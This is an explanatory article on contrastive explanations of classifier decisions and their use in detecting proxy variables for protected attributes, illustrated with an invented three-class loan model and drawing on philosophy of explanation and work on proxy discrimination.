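# Contrastive explanations of classifier decisions and the detection of hidden proxy variables

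## What does a contrastive explanation explain?

Contrastive explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers of science developed the idea from the 1970s to describe how people explain events, and computer scientists later adopted it to explain the decisions of computer programs. Such explanations could be used to find out whether a program that must ignore a person's race or gender relies on something else that stands in for it.

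A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes based on a description of the case. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a loan application "approve" or "decline". The items in the description, such as income or existing debt, are called features. Many classifiers compute a number for each class, called a score or logit, and pick the class with the highest score. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that decisions may not or should not be based on.

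Feature attribution is a common way to explain a classifier's decision. It gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output, but does not explicitly include a "rather than". A contrastive explanation always includes one, and the choice of alternative can completely change the answer.

### A small loan model

An invented loan model sorts applications into three classes: decline, review (by a member of staff) and approve. Its features are debt and income, both in arbitrary units, and area, which is set by which of two equally populated districts the applicant lives in. Area is 1 for the district where 80% of residents belong to a protected group, and 0 for the district where 20% do. One applicant has debt 2.5, income 1 and area 1.

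| Class | Score | The applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | debt + area | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 |
| Review | 0.2 × debt + area + 0.8 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.3 |
| Approve | 2 × income | 2 × 1 = 2.0 |

The model declines the application because Decline has the highest score. None of the formulas includes membership of the protected group, but area may be a proxy for it, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The applicant will want to know why the model declined, but that question is imprecise.

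### Fact, foil and contrast class

The best-known illustration concerns Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. In a version used by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." The exchange probably never took place. The blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* (Evolving Thoughts) calls it apocryphal, and *I rob banks because that's where the money is* (O'Toole, 2013) notes that Sutton denied the remark in a 1976 book. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery stores. His reply is a good answer to the second question but doesn't help with the first, because honest people also know where the money is.

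The fact is what happened, in this case that Sutton robs banks. The foil is the alternative the questioner compares it with, and the contrast class is the set of alternatives from which the foil comes. The priest's contrast class consists of other ways to make a living, while Sutton's consists of other places to rob. In the loan example, the fact is the decision to decline, and the contrast class consists of review and approve.

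The term "contrast class" comes from the philosopher van Fraassen's *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), where he wrote the general form of a why-question as "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", with P as the fact and X as the contrast class. He credited the underlying point to Garfinkel, Jon Dorling and, earliest, Bengt Hannson, who circulated unpublished work on it in 1974. In the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the alternatives are the other fruits in the garden if the stress falls on "apple", and other things to do with an apple, such as handing it back to Eve, if it falls on "eat". Hunger explains why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back, but not why he picked an apple rather than another fruit.

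Speakers seldom state the contrast class, because the context usually makes it clear. Van Fraassen concluded from this that the facts and the accepted scientific theories, even together, do not settle what explains an event. His example, taken from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, is a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. All of them may be right, yet their answers do not add up to one larger explanation. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. On this view, even an omniscient being would have no complete explanation of the accident, only the information needed to answer any question someone asked about it.

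### Lipton's difference condition

A contrast class makes the question definite but does not determine what makes an answer good. Hannson proposed that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. Van Fraassen objected that mere correlations pass this test. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so taking it would explain why a patient recovered rather than stayed ill, even if it had no effect. By the same test, a falling barometer would explain a storm.

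The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that an explanation of a contrast cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Later writers call this the difference condition. Suppose Smith contracts paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but no longer explains the contrast. Similarly, a drought can explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. It cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but a lack of food reserves might.

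Lipton's difference condition is modelled on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which, like a controlled experiment, compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and looks for the cause in that difference. Lipton preferred it to David Lewis's test, which requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Both tests accept the invitation from Monash as an explanation and reject his wish to be among friends, because he had friends in both places. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, but it would plainly fail to explain his choice. The difference condition would rule it out, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

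A contrastive explanation can be more useful than a list of all the causes. Lipton imagined a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to lead to the fault. A specific foil narrows down the many ways the fact could have failed to happen. It also holds fixed everything the fact and foil have in common, including things the questioner does not know about.

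This last feature makes it harder to discover what a decision depends on, because the answer leaves out whatever the fact and foil share, even if it played a large part in bringing the fact about. Someone who asks only about Monash and Oxford, for example, will not hear about the wish for company. Some evidence suggests that focusing on a contrast also narrows people's attention. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* reports an experiment with 340 adults in which participants who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering other patterns that also predicted the outcome.

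Lipton listed several problems he had not solved, and two of them matter for classifiers. First, the condition works smoothly when there are two actual cases, like Smith and Jones, but some contrastive questions involve only one. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, the rise in temperature clearly made the difference, but there is no second thermometer to compare. The same problem arises when someone asks why a model declined an application rather than approving it. Second, real cases tend to contain several differences at once, some of which work against each other, and the condition gives no way to weigh them, although a classifier's scores at least provide numbers to work with.

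A more basic objection is that contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" is simply two ordinary questions, "why P?" and "why not Q?". Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, calls this the conjunctive theory. In Lipton's counterexample, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it leaves open why he went out at all. Gijsbers gives a starker example, in which someone hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This person has the same preference as Lipton, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason they are sitting in a theatre. Someone answering the contrastive question, unlike someone answering the two separate questions, can assume that either P or Q was going to happen. This reply seems sound, and it also accounts for Sutton's answer, which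 assumed that he was going to rob something.

### From philosophy to artificial intelligence

The computer scientist Tim Miller did the most to bring these ideas into research on explaining AI systems. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His first main finding was that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they do not mention the other. He illustrated the benefit of contrastive explanation with a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. If someone asks why it labeled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", the program can answer that the animal has six legs. Flies also have six legs, so this does not establish that the animal is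 a beetle, but the answer can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, which an explanation without a foil would have to cover.

Miller distinguished this from causal attribution, which means extracting and displaying the chain of causes behind a decision. He thought much of the existing work on explainable AI stopped at causal attribution. Other work addressed contrastive questions but gave separate, complete explanations of the fact and the foil, leaving the reader to find the difference. Language researchers soon followed his lead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) considered text classifiers that explain their decisions by highlighting words. They concluded from the cognitive research that an explanation has to be contrastive to mean anything tangible to people, and built a classifier that highlights words contrastively.

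Most of this evidence is about listeners, and it gives good reason to think that people find contrastive answers natural and easy to use. It gives much less reason to think that these answers reveal more of what a program computes. Miller even allowed that a persuasive explanation might sometimes matter more than the true cause when the aim is to win a person's trust, but someone checking a classifier for discrimination needs to know the true cause.

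Some authors call the foil a "counterfactual", a word that writers on causation already use for something else. Miller's review avoids this ambiguity by keeping "foil" for a different outcome and "counterfactual" for a situation in which the cause is different. For a classifier, a foil is another decision, and a counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would receive that decision. In the beetle example, the label "spider" is a foil, and the picture redrawn so that the program would label it "spider" is a counterfactual. One foil can have many counterfactuals, since there is usually more than one way to change an input and get the same decision.

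### Contrasts within a case, between cases and over time

The fact and the foil can concern different cases. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguished three kinds of contrast, in a scheme that Miller reproduces.

| Contrast | General form | A loan applicant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Within an object (P-contrast) | Why does *a* have property P rather than Q? | Why did the model decline my application rather than approve it? |
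| Between objects (O-contrast) | Why does *a* have property P while *b* has Q? | Why did the model decline my application and approve my neighbour's? |
| Over time (T-contrast) | Why does *a* have P at one time and Q at another? | Why did the model decline my application this year and approve it last year? |

They added a fourth type, the plain question "Why does *a* have P?", and denied that it always has an implicit foil. They thought people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive questions when something surprises them. Gijsbers disagrees and reads every plain question as "why P rather than not P?". The dispute matters in practice when a classifier has three or more classes, because "not declined", for example, can cover both review and approval.

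The first two rows of the table require different analyses. A contrast within one application involves one input and the scores of two classes, while a contrast between applicants involves two inputs, the second of which is called a reference case. Gijsbers argues that the answer to such a question is really two explanations, which apply the same general rule once to each person. In a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller uses "Why P rather than Q?" when Q is hypothetical and "Why P but Q?" when both happened, in different situations.

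*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) expresses both kinds in description logic, a family of formal languages for stating facts and rules. In its example, a company hires anyone who is qualified and an expert in AI, and publishing in an AI field is enough to count as an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice gets the job because she publishes in machine learning, while Bob publishes in pure mathematics and is not hired. Under a slightly modified version of Lipton's condition, the answer to "why Alice and not Bob?" is the difference in their fields of publication, and the qualification they share does not explain the contrast. Why the system classes Bob as a theorist rather than an AI expert is a separate question, since it concerns one person and two classes.

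The purpose of the question matters too. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, distinguish foils that people expected from foils that they would prefer. In 2006, 61% of Belgians of working age had a job. One can ask why the figure was not 64.4%, the European average, which one might have expected, or why it was not the European Union's target of 70%. The first question comes from surprise, and a good answer identifies a cause that the questioner overlooked. The second comes from a wish to improve matters, and an answer is adequate only if it cites a difference that somebody can change. They imagine two neighbouring cities after a summer of heavy rain in both. One has a cholera outbreak, and the other does not because it had built sewers, which the first city could also build.

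A loan applicant who hopes to succeed next time has good reason to insist on an explanation limited to causes she can change. An auditor who suspects discrimination does not, because the features that most need attention may be ones the applicant can do little about, such as the district where she lives.

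## What makes a variable a hidden proxy?

Developers who want a model to ignore race or gender often start by deleting that column from its data. This approach, called blindness or unawareness, tends to fail because the remaining columns contain much of the same information. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, on census records of about 48,000 Americans. The tree predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers treated a prediction of high income as an approved loan. They had removed gender from the data, but the tree's first test was on "relationship", a column for each person's position in the household. In the same dataset, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) counted 19,715 men and one woman under "husband", and 2,328 women and three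 men under "wife", so this column reveals the gender of nearly half the people in the data (*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*).

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that such results are to be expected when a protected trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly. A learning algorithm searches its training data for anything that correlates with the outcome, without any theory of why, and features that correlate with the trait are then useful for prediction. Deleting the obvious proxies leads the algorithm to less obvious ones. An insurer might withhold genetic test results and family history from its model, which could then pick up the same risk from customers' television habits, spending and movements. The danger is smaller when the trait predicts the outcome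 only through something measurable, such as whether a person finished college, because a model that has the education records gains little from a proxy for the trait.

### Capacity, use and impact

The word "proxy" covers claims that need different evidence. One needs only data on who lives where to check that "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", but must also examine the model to check that "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". Both quoted sentences come from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey that breaks earlier definitions down into seven relationships.

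| Relationship | What it means |
|---|---|
| Proxy capacity | The feature predicts the protected attribute |
| Proxy use | The feature helps to determine the model's output |
| Target unused | The model does not use the protected attribute itself |
| Bottom-line impact | The model's decisions correlate with the protected attribute |
| Consequential use | Use of the feature causes that correlation |
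| Substitution | The model uses the feature because it does not use the protected attribute |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because the feature predicts the protected attribute |

Capacity is a matter of degree, and almost every feature has some. In the loan model, guessing from area alone whether an applicant belongs to the protected group would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Capacity also varies with the population, since a feature might correlate strongly with race in Atlanta but not across Georgia. It can also depend on other features. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of immigration if you also know which country they live in.

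A feature can have the capacity to serve as a proxy without the model using it as one. Weerts and colleagues note that an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but this does not mean that every face recognition program trained on them relies on skin colour. The simplest test of use is to change the feature while holding every other input fixed, and check whether the output ever changes. Area meets this test in the loan model, which refuses an applicant with debt 1.5 and income 1 if area is 1 but approves the same applicant if area is 0.

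Even capacity and use together may not amount to proxy discrimination. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia correlates with race, so a test for the variant has some capacity for race. But a model that predicts who will develop the disease uses the test because the variant causes the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race. Requiring capacity-induced use would exclude this case, but such use is difficult to establish. One method is to train the model twice, with and without the protected attribute. If the weight on zip code falls when race is available, zip code was partly standing in for race. This method can mislead when two features always have the same value. Ridge regression, a common technique that spreads weight across features, gives each of them a weight of 0.5, whereas either alone would get 1, so whichever one the auditor tests will look like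 a proxy for the other.

### Two definitions with an extra condition

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxies with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is any variable downstream of the protected attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if

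P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′,

where R is the prediction and P the proxy. The "do" means that someone sets the proxy to a value, as in an experiment, rather than picking out people who already have that value.

Setting the proxy also changes whatever the proxy influences. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model for programmers that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Software students start programming earlier, so changing an applicant's degree subject would also change their experience and hence the prediction. The model could therefore discriminate by degree subject even though it hardly uses it directly.

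A predictor can also pass the test while using the proxy directly. Suppose another feature X rises by β for each unit increase in the proxy P, and the prediction is λ₁P + λ₂X. Raising P by one unit then changes the prediction by λ₁ + λ₂β. If β is 2 and λ₂ is 3, a weight of −6 on P cancels its indirect effect through X, and the predictor passes. Kilbertus and colleagues use such cancellation to repair models. But raising P by one unit while holding X fixed would still lower the prediction by 6, so the two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

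Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute it stands in for. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health both makes people willing to do this and lowers their healthcare costs, but neither causes the other.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on why the feature is useful, so it amounts to capacity-induced use. Suppose a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants are highly predictive of certain cancers, and members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. The insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information, but probably not for race, even if African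 Americans end up paying more, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

This is closest to the ordinary idea of a stand-in, but an explanation of a single decision cannot establish it. The explanation might show that membership raised the price, but it cannot show why membership predicts claims, because the reason lies in the population the model learned from.

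### Four ways to run a bank

Datta and colleagues require only capacity and use, but they look for both inside the program. In their examples, a bank decides on home loans in four zip codes. The residents of w1 and w2 are mostly white, and those of b1 and b2 are mostly black.

| Example | The bank's rule | Do offers correlate with race? | Does the bank use race or a proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Decide by race | Yes | Yes |
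| Inferred use | Lend in w1 and w2 | Yes | Yes |
| No use | Lend in w1 and b1 | No | No |
| Masked use | Lend in w1 and w2, but balance the figures with offers to people who don't want loans | No | Yes |

In a simple version of masked use, the bank makes offers to interested people in zip codes w1 and w2 and to uninterested people in b1 and b2. If half the residents of each zip code are interested, half of each racial group gets offers, so the offer rates show no racial gap. But the black residents who get offers are the ones least likely to accept them.

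An auditor who compared only approval rates could not tell masked use of race from no use, because the difference lies in an intermediate step. The masked rule first sorts zip codes into {w1, w2} and {b1, b2}, which amounts to sorting by race, and then acts on the result. The harmless rule sorts them into {w1, b1} and {w2, b2}, a grouping unrelated to race in which w1 and b1 might be the suburbs.

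The formal definition splits a program into two parts. The first computes an intermediate value X from the inputs, and the second computes the decision from X and the inputs. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute Z if there is a split in which X is a proxy for Z and changing X alone can change the decision.

In the strict version, X is a proxy for Z only if each determines the other, meaning that there are functions f and g such that Z = f(X) and X = g(Z) for everyone in the population. If prediction in one direction were enough, zip code would be a proxy for race in the harmless example too, because it predicts race. Most machine-learned models would also count as using a proxy, because a large enough set of inputs can usually predict any protected attribute. The two-way requirement also narrows the proxy to the part of an input that tracks the protected attribute, so if only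 the last digit of a zip code tracks race, only that digit is a proxy.

A definition that requires a proxy and the protected attribute to reveal each other has some strange results. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the number does not count as a proxy. Datta and colleagues told Tschantz that they would describe the locker number as something from which a program can compute the locker room, which is a proxy.

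Perfect proxies are rare, so in practice both conditions are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Capacity is measured by normalized mutual information, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 for perfect proxies. Influence is measured by the probability that the decision changes when the intermediate value is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. A variable can have a low capacity score and still predict group membership well. In the loan model, area scores only about 0.16 but identifies group membership correctly 80% of the time.

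They also applied the measure to a promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The association with race was 0.044 for the rule as a whole, but 0.051 and 0.060 for its branches for lieutenants and captains. The intermediate steps were therefore more strongly associated with race than the final result was. The differences are small, and an auditor who thought to compare results by rank could have found them without seeing the rule.

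### What querying a model can establish

This definition depends on how a program is written as well as on what it outputs. Datta and colleagues adopted it after proving that no definition based on input-output behaviour alone could have four properties they considered natural:

- **Explicit use.** A model has proxy use if the protected attribute is one of its inputs and affects its output.
- **Preprocessing.** The model still has proxy use if someone replaces an input with a calculation that always produces the same value from the other inputs.
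- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- **Independence.** A model has no proxy use if its inputs are independent of the protected attribute.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) give the proof in a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. Let Z be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 equally common, and let X be a fair coin toss, also 0 or 1, that is independent of Z. Let Y be 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

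1. A model takes Y and Z and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Z affects the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use.
2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, it still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with the calculation that produces it from X and Z. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use.
4. Z now enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the output is simply X. Remove Z, which no longer affects anything. By the dummy property, the model still has proxy use.
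5. The only remaining input is the coin toss X, which is independent of Z. By independence, the model has no proxy use, which is a contradiction.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining the program's text, where Z remains visible even if its effects cancel out. Many contrastive explanations instead come from changing a model's inputs and recording the outputs. Two programs can give the same output for every input even though only one of them computes a proxy along the way, so querying a program is not enough to tell whether it has proxy use in this sense.

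Queries can still show that zip code affects a decision, and population data can show that zip code predicts race. A patient auditor could discover the masked rule by noticing that the bank treats w1 and w2 alike and reverses the treatment in b1 and b2. It is also debatable whether a hidden intermediate step matters when two programs treat everyone identically. Someone who thinks it doesn't can drop the preprocessing property and keep a definition based on behaviour.

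Datta and colleagues concede that a developer could write a program to evade their method of reading the code. Their software could also miss many weak proxies that together had a strong influence, and it did not handle deep neural networks.

An auditor who has only a record of past decisions, and cannot query the model, is in an even weaker position. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that different causal structures can produce identical data, so statistics on the data cannot, in general, show whether a protected attribute affects predictions only through routes that the analyst considers legitimate.

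### Simple proxies, complex proxies and the law

Weerts and colleagues distinguish a simple proxy, which is a single feature that reveals a protected attribute, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveals it only in combination. Their example of a complex proxy involves a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, neither attendance nor age alone is a good predictor of sex. But anyone who went there and is above a certain age must be male. X and Y in the proof are an extreme case, since neither alone carries any information about Z, but together they determine it.

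Simple correlations can miss combinations of features that together predict the protected attribute. A better check is to train a second model to predict the attribute from the features, preferably a model of the same type as the audited one, so that it can find the same kinds of pattern. It is harder to test whether the audited model uses this information. With a simple proxy, the auditor can change one feature and query the model again. To test whether a model uses skin colour in photographs, she would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. A map of the pixels that most affect the output cannot show that the model uses skin colour, because it may be sensitive to a face for other reasons.

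The strength of the link between a proxy and a protected attribute can also decide a court case. In EU and UK law, using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can amount to direct discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify. Weaker proxies usually fall under indirect discrimination, which a company can defend as a proportionate way to achieve a reasonable aim. In one British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not, so the court treated the rule as direct sex discrimination.

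Courts have not set a clear threshold for an inextricable link. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that the link must be deterministic, meaning that the person would have been treated differently but for the characteristic. They infer that the proxy must also have significantly influenced the outcome. They think "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly qualify. All 23 people from Laos in the census data are in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander", but they are more doubtful about country of birth because the sample is tiny and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to presume that everyone from one country has the same ethnic origin. On this reading, using area in the loan model would probably be indirect discrimination at most, because a fifth of the district's residents are outside the protected group.

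### A test for revealing values

Lenders that screen many features want a consistent rule for flagging proxies, and Sharma (2026) proposed one in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart Network, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

Common measures of association average over the whole population, so they can miss a feature that strongly predicts group membership for only a few people. Sharma instead divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten groups of equal size, and calculates the protected group's share of each. The test flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T. In one simulation, 20% of people belonged to the protected group, but among the 1% with a rare value of the feature, 92% did. The test easily flagged the feature, although its correlation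 with group membership was only 0.19.

A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes inconsistently, so Sharma fixes the strength of evidence instead. This is the Bayes factor B, which says how many times more common a region is among group members than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds in the whole population. If p is the group's share of the population, its base rate, the threshold therefore satisfies

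T / (1 − T) = B × p / (1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − T)(1 − p) gives T(1 − p) = Bp(1 − T). Collecting the terms in T gives T(1 − p + Bp) = Bp, and so

T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp).

For a group that makes up half the population, B = 19 gives a threshold of 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, the threshold is

T = (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 ≈ 0.37.

If the threshold were 0.95 for every group, the test would need a Bayes factor of about 614 to flag anything for the 3% group, but only 4.75 for a group that made up 80% of the population.

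At a threshold of 0.37, the test can flag a region in which 63% of people do not belong to the group. The group's share of such a region is about twelve times its normal share, but the region would be a poor way to identify individual members. The result also depends heavily on the choice of B. Area in the loan model has a Bayes factor of 4, because 80% of the protected group live in district 1 compared with 20% of everyone else. The test would flag area at B = 3, the value Sharma uses in an example about education and race, but not at B = 19.

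The lender chooses B and the size of the regions. If the regions are too small, chance alone will produce false alarms, since a region that contains one person from the group and nobody else has a share of 100%. The test measures only the capacity of single features to reveal group membership, not whether a model uses them. Several features that each stay below the threshold may still reveal membership together.

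### Who decides whether a proxy is acceptable?

Datta and colleagues rely on human experts, whom they call a normative judgment oracle, to decide whether each proxy the software finds is acceptable. In one test, they removed gender from Japanese credit data and trained a new model. The model first checked whether the applicant was jobless, which was more strongly associated with gender than its final decision was. They suggest that a lender could excuse the use of this proxy as a business necessity, since unemployment is relevant to the ability to repay. Their companion paper describes a model that predicted which students would fail a class. Study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but they considered it acceptable because it is clearly relevant to grades. They would have worried more if the father's education had been the proxy.

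Relevance alone cannot always determine whether a variable is a hidden proxy. Prince and Schwarcz argue that some laws forbid the use of a trait precisely because it is predictive. A ban on genetic discrimination protects people with worrying test results from losing jobs or insurance, and a model that produces the same outcome through a relevant proxy defeats the ban's purpose. They also expect companies to show easily that a predictive model is a business necessity.

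Kilbertus and colleagues put the judgment into the causal graph, where the analyst can mark a variable as "resolving" if she accepts the protected attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. In a famous set of Berkeley admissions figures, women had a lower overall acceptance rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Whether this was discrimination depends on whether one accepts department choice as a legitimate reason for the difference, which admissions data cannot settle.

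Tschantz concludes that there is no single correct definition of proxy discrimination, and that a strict ban on it would rule out almost all classification. Someone therefore has to decide which proxies to tolerate. In lending, this is often the lender, subject to the courts and regulators. Lenders already accept credit scores, although these differ between demographic groups. Sharma suggests using the Bayes factors of such accepted features as reference points when setting B, which would mean judging new proxies against those that lenders already use.

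## How does "why X rather than Y?" change the list of important features?

An ordinary feature attribution explains a single number, usually the score of the class the classifier chose. The simplest way to make it contrastive is to explain the margin, which is the score of the fact minus the score of the foil. The attribution method can stay the same, but the list of important features may be very different, and a proxy near the top of the old list may be missing from the new one.

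### Subtracting the foil

Many attribution methods are linear in the output. This means that the attributions for the difference between two outputs are the difference between their attributions. If A is a feature's attribution, F the score of the fact and G the score of the foil, then

A(F − G) = A(F) − A(G).

This kind of contrastive explanation is therefore one ordinary explanation minus another. A feature that adds the same amount to the scores for both X and Y cancels out, however large the amount.

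One linear method is gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the rate at which the score changes with that feature. In the loan model, these rates are the coefficients in the formulas, so the applicant's debt of 2.5 contributes 2.5 to Decline but only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to Review. The method implicitly compares the applicant with a reference case in which every feature is zero.

| Question | Debt | Income | Area | Constant | Total |
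|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why decline? | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Why decline rather than review? | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Why decline rather than approve? | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Negative numbers favour the foil. The −0.8 comes from the constant in the formula for Review, which makes review more likely for everyone.

Area is the second most important feature in the ordinary explanation. It disappears from the list when the foil is Review and returns when the foil is Approve. All three rows are correct. Moving the applicant to the other district would lower the scores for Decline and Review equally, so it could not affect the choice between them, but it would cut Decline's lead over Approve from 1.5 to 0.5. An auditor who compared Decline only with the runner-up, Review, would find no sign of the proxy.

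This is a numerical version of Lipton's difference condition, because area is a cause of the high score for Decline that has an exact counterpart in the score for Review. It also offers a way around two of the problems Lipton left open, since it needs only one applicant and can weigh differences that work against each other, such as the applicant's debt and income.

Researchers who debug models often welcome the cancellation. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used margins to study the mistakes of language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The fact was the first wrong token, and the foil was a token that would have led to a correct answer. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan without commas, but a small model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. In a larger model, the word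 "commas" in the instruction had counted against writing a comma, but in the small model it had not.

The subtraction removes what Tan and colleagues call "shared, failure-irrelevant computation", but evidence that two classes share may still matter to the person affected. For example, area raises Decline and Review equally, and both outcomes keep the applicant from being approved. The approach also depends on finding a suitable foil, which Tan and colleagues managed for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. Even with a foil, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

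### Why the score of one class can mislead

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a strong argument against relying on the ordinary explanation, even though that explanation did show area. Adding the same amount to every class's score does not change any decision, but it can completely change the attributions for a single class.

Suppose someone subtracts area from all three formulas in the loan model.

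| Class | Original score | Rewritten score |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | debt + area | debt |
| Review | 0.2 × debt + area + 0.8 | 0.2 × debt + 0.8 |
| Approve | 2 × income | 2 × income − area |

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but area now has an importance of 0 in the answer to "why decline?". The answers to the two contrastive questions do not change. Area still contributes 1.0 to the choice of decline rather than approve, because it now lowers Approve instead of raising Decline.

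A lender could therefore hide the proxy from an ordinary attribution without changing how it treats anyone. Margins prevent this if the auditor checks enough of them. In a model with linear formulas like these, a feature that drops out of the margin against every foil has the same coefficient in every formula, so it cannot affect any decision. The loan model requires only two comparisons, but a language model may have tens of thousands of possible next tokens to compare.

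### Methods that do not subtract cleanly

Gradient norm, a common attribution method, is not linear. It measures how strongly an output responds to a feature, regardless of direction. In the loan model, raising income by one unit changes Decline by 0 and Approve by 2. The gradient norm of the margin is |0 − 2| = 2, but subtracting Approve's norm from Decline's gives 0 − 2 = −2.

The error can also hide a feature. If a feature raised the fact's score by 1 and lowered the foil's by 1, subtracting one norm from the other would give zero, even though the margin changed by 2. The method must therefore be applied to the margin itself, as in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022). Even then, the result does not show whether the feature favoured the fact or the foil.

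Some methods for explaining image classifiers have a similar problem because they discard negative values or take absolute values at the end. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) had to remove such steps from two methods to make them contrastive. One of them, FullGrad, then produced heatmaps that were negative everywhere and showed a contrast only after the researchers rescaled them.

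### The foil inside a probability

Some tools explain the probability of a class instead of its score. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Since the probability of each class depends on the scores of the others, an explanation of it is already contrastive, even if nobody has chosen a foil.

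Taking logarithms makes the foil visible:

log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k).

The gradient, meaning the rate of change with respect to each feature, is then

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k.

The last term is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, gives the same expression, multiplied by p_c, for the probability itself.

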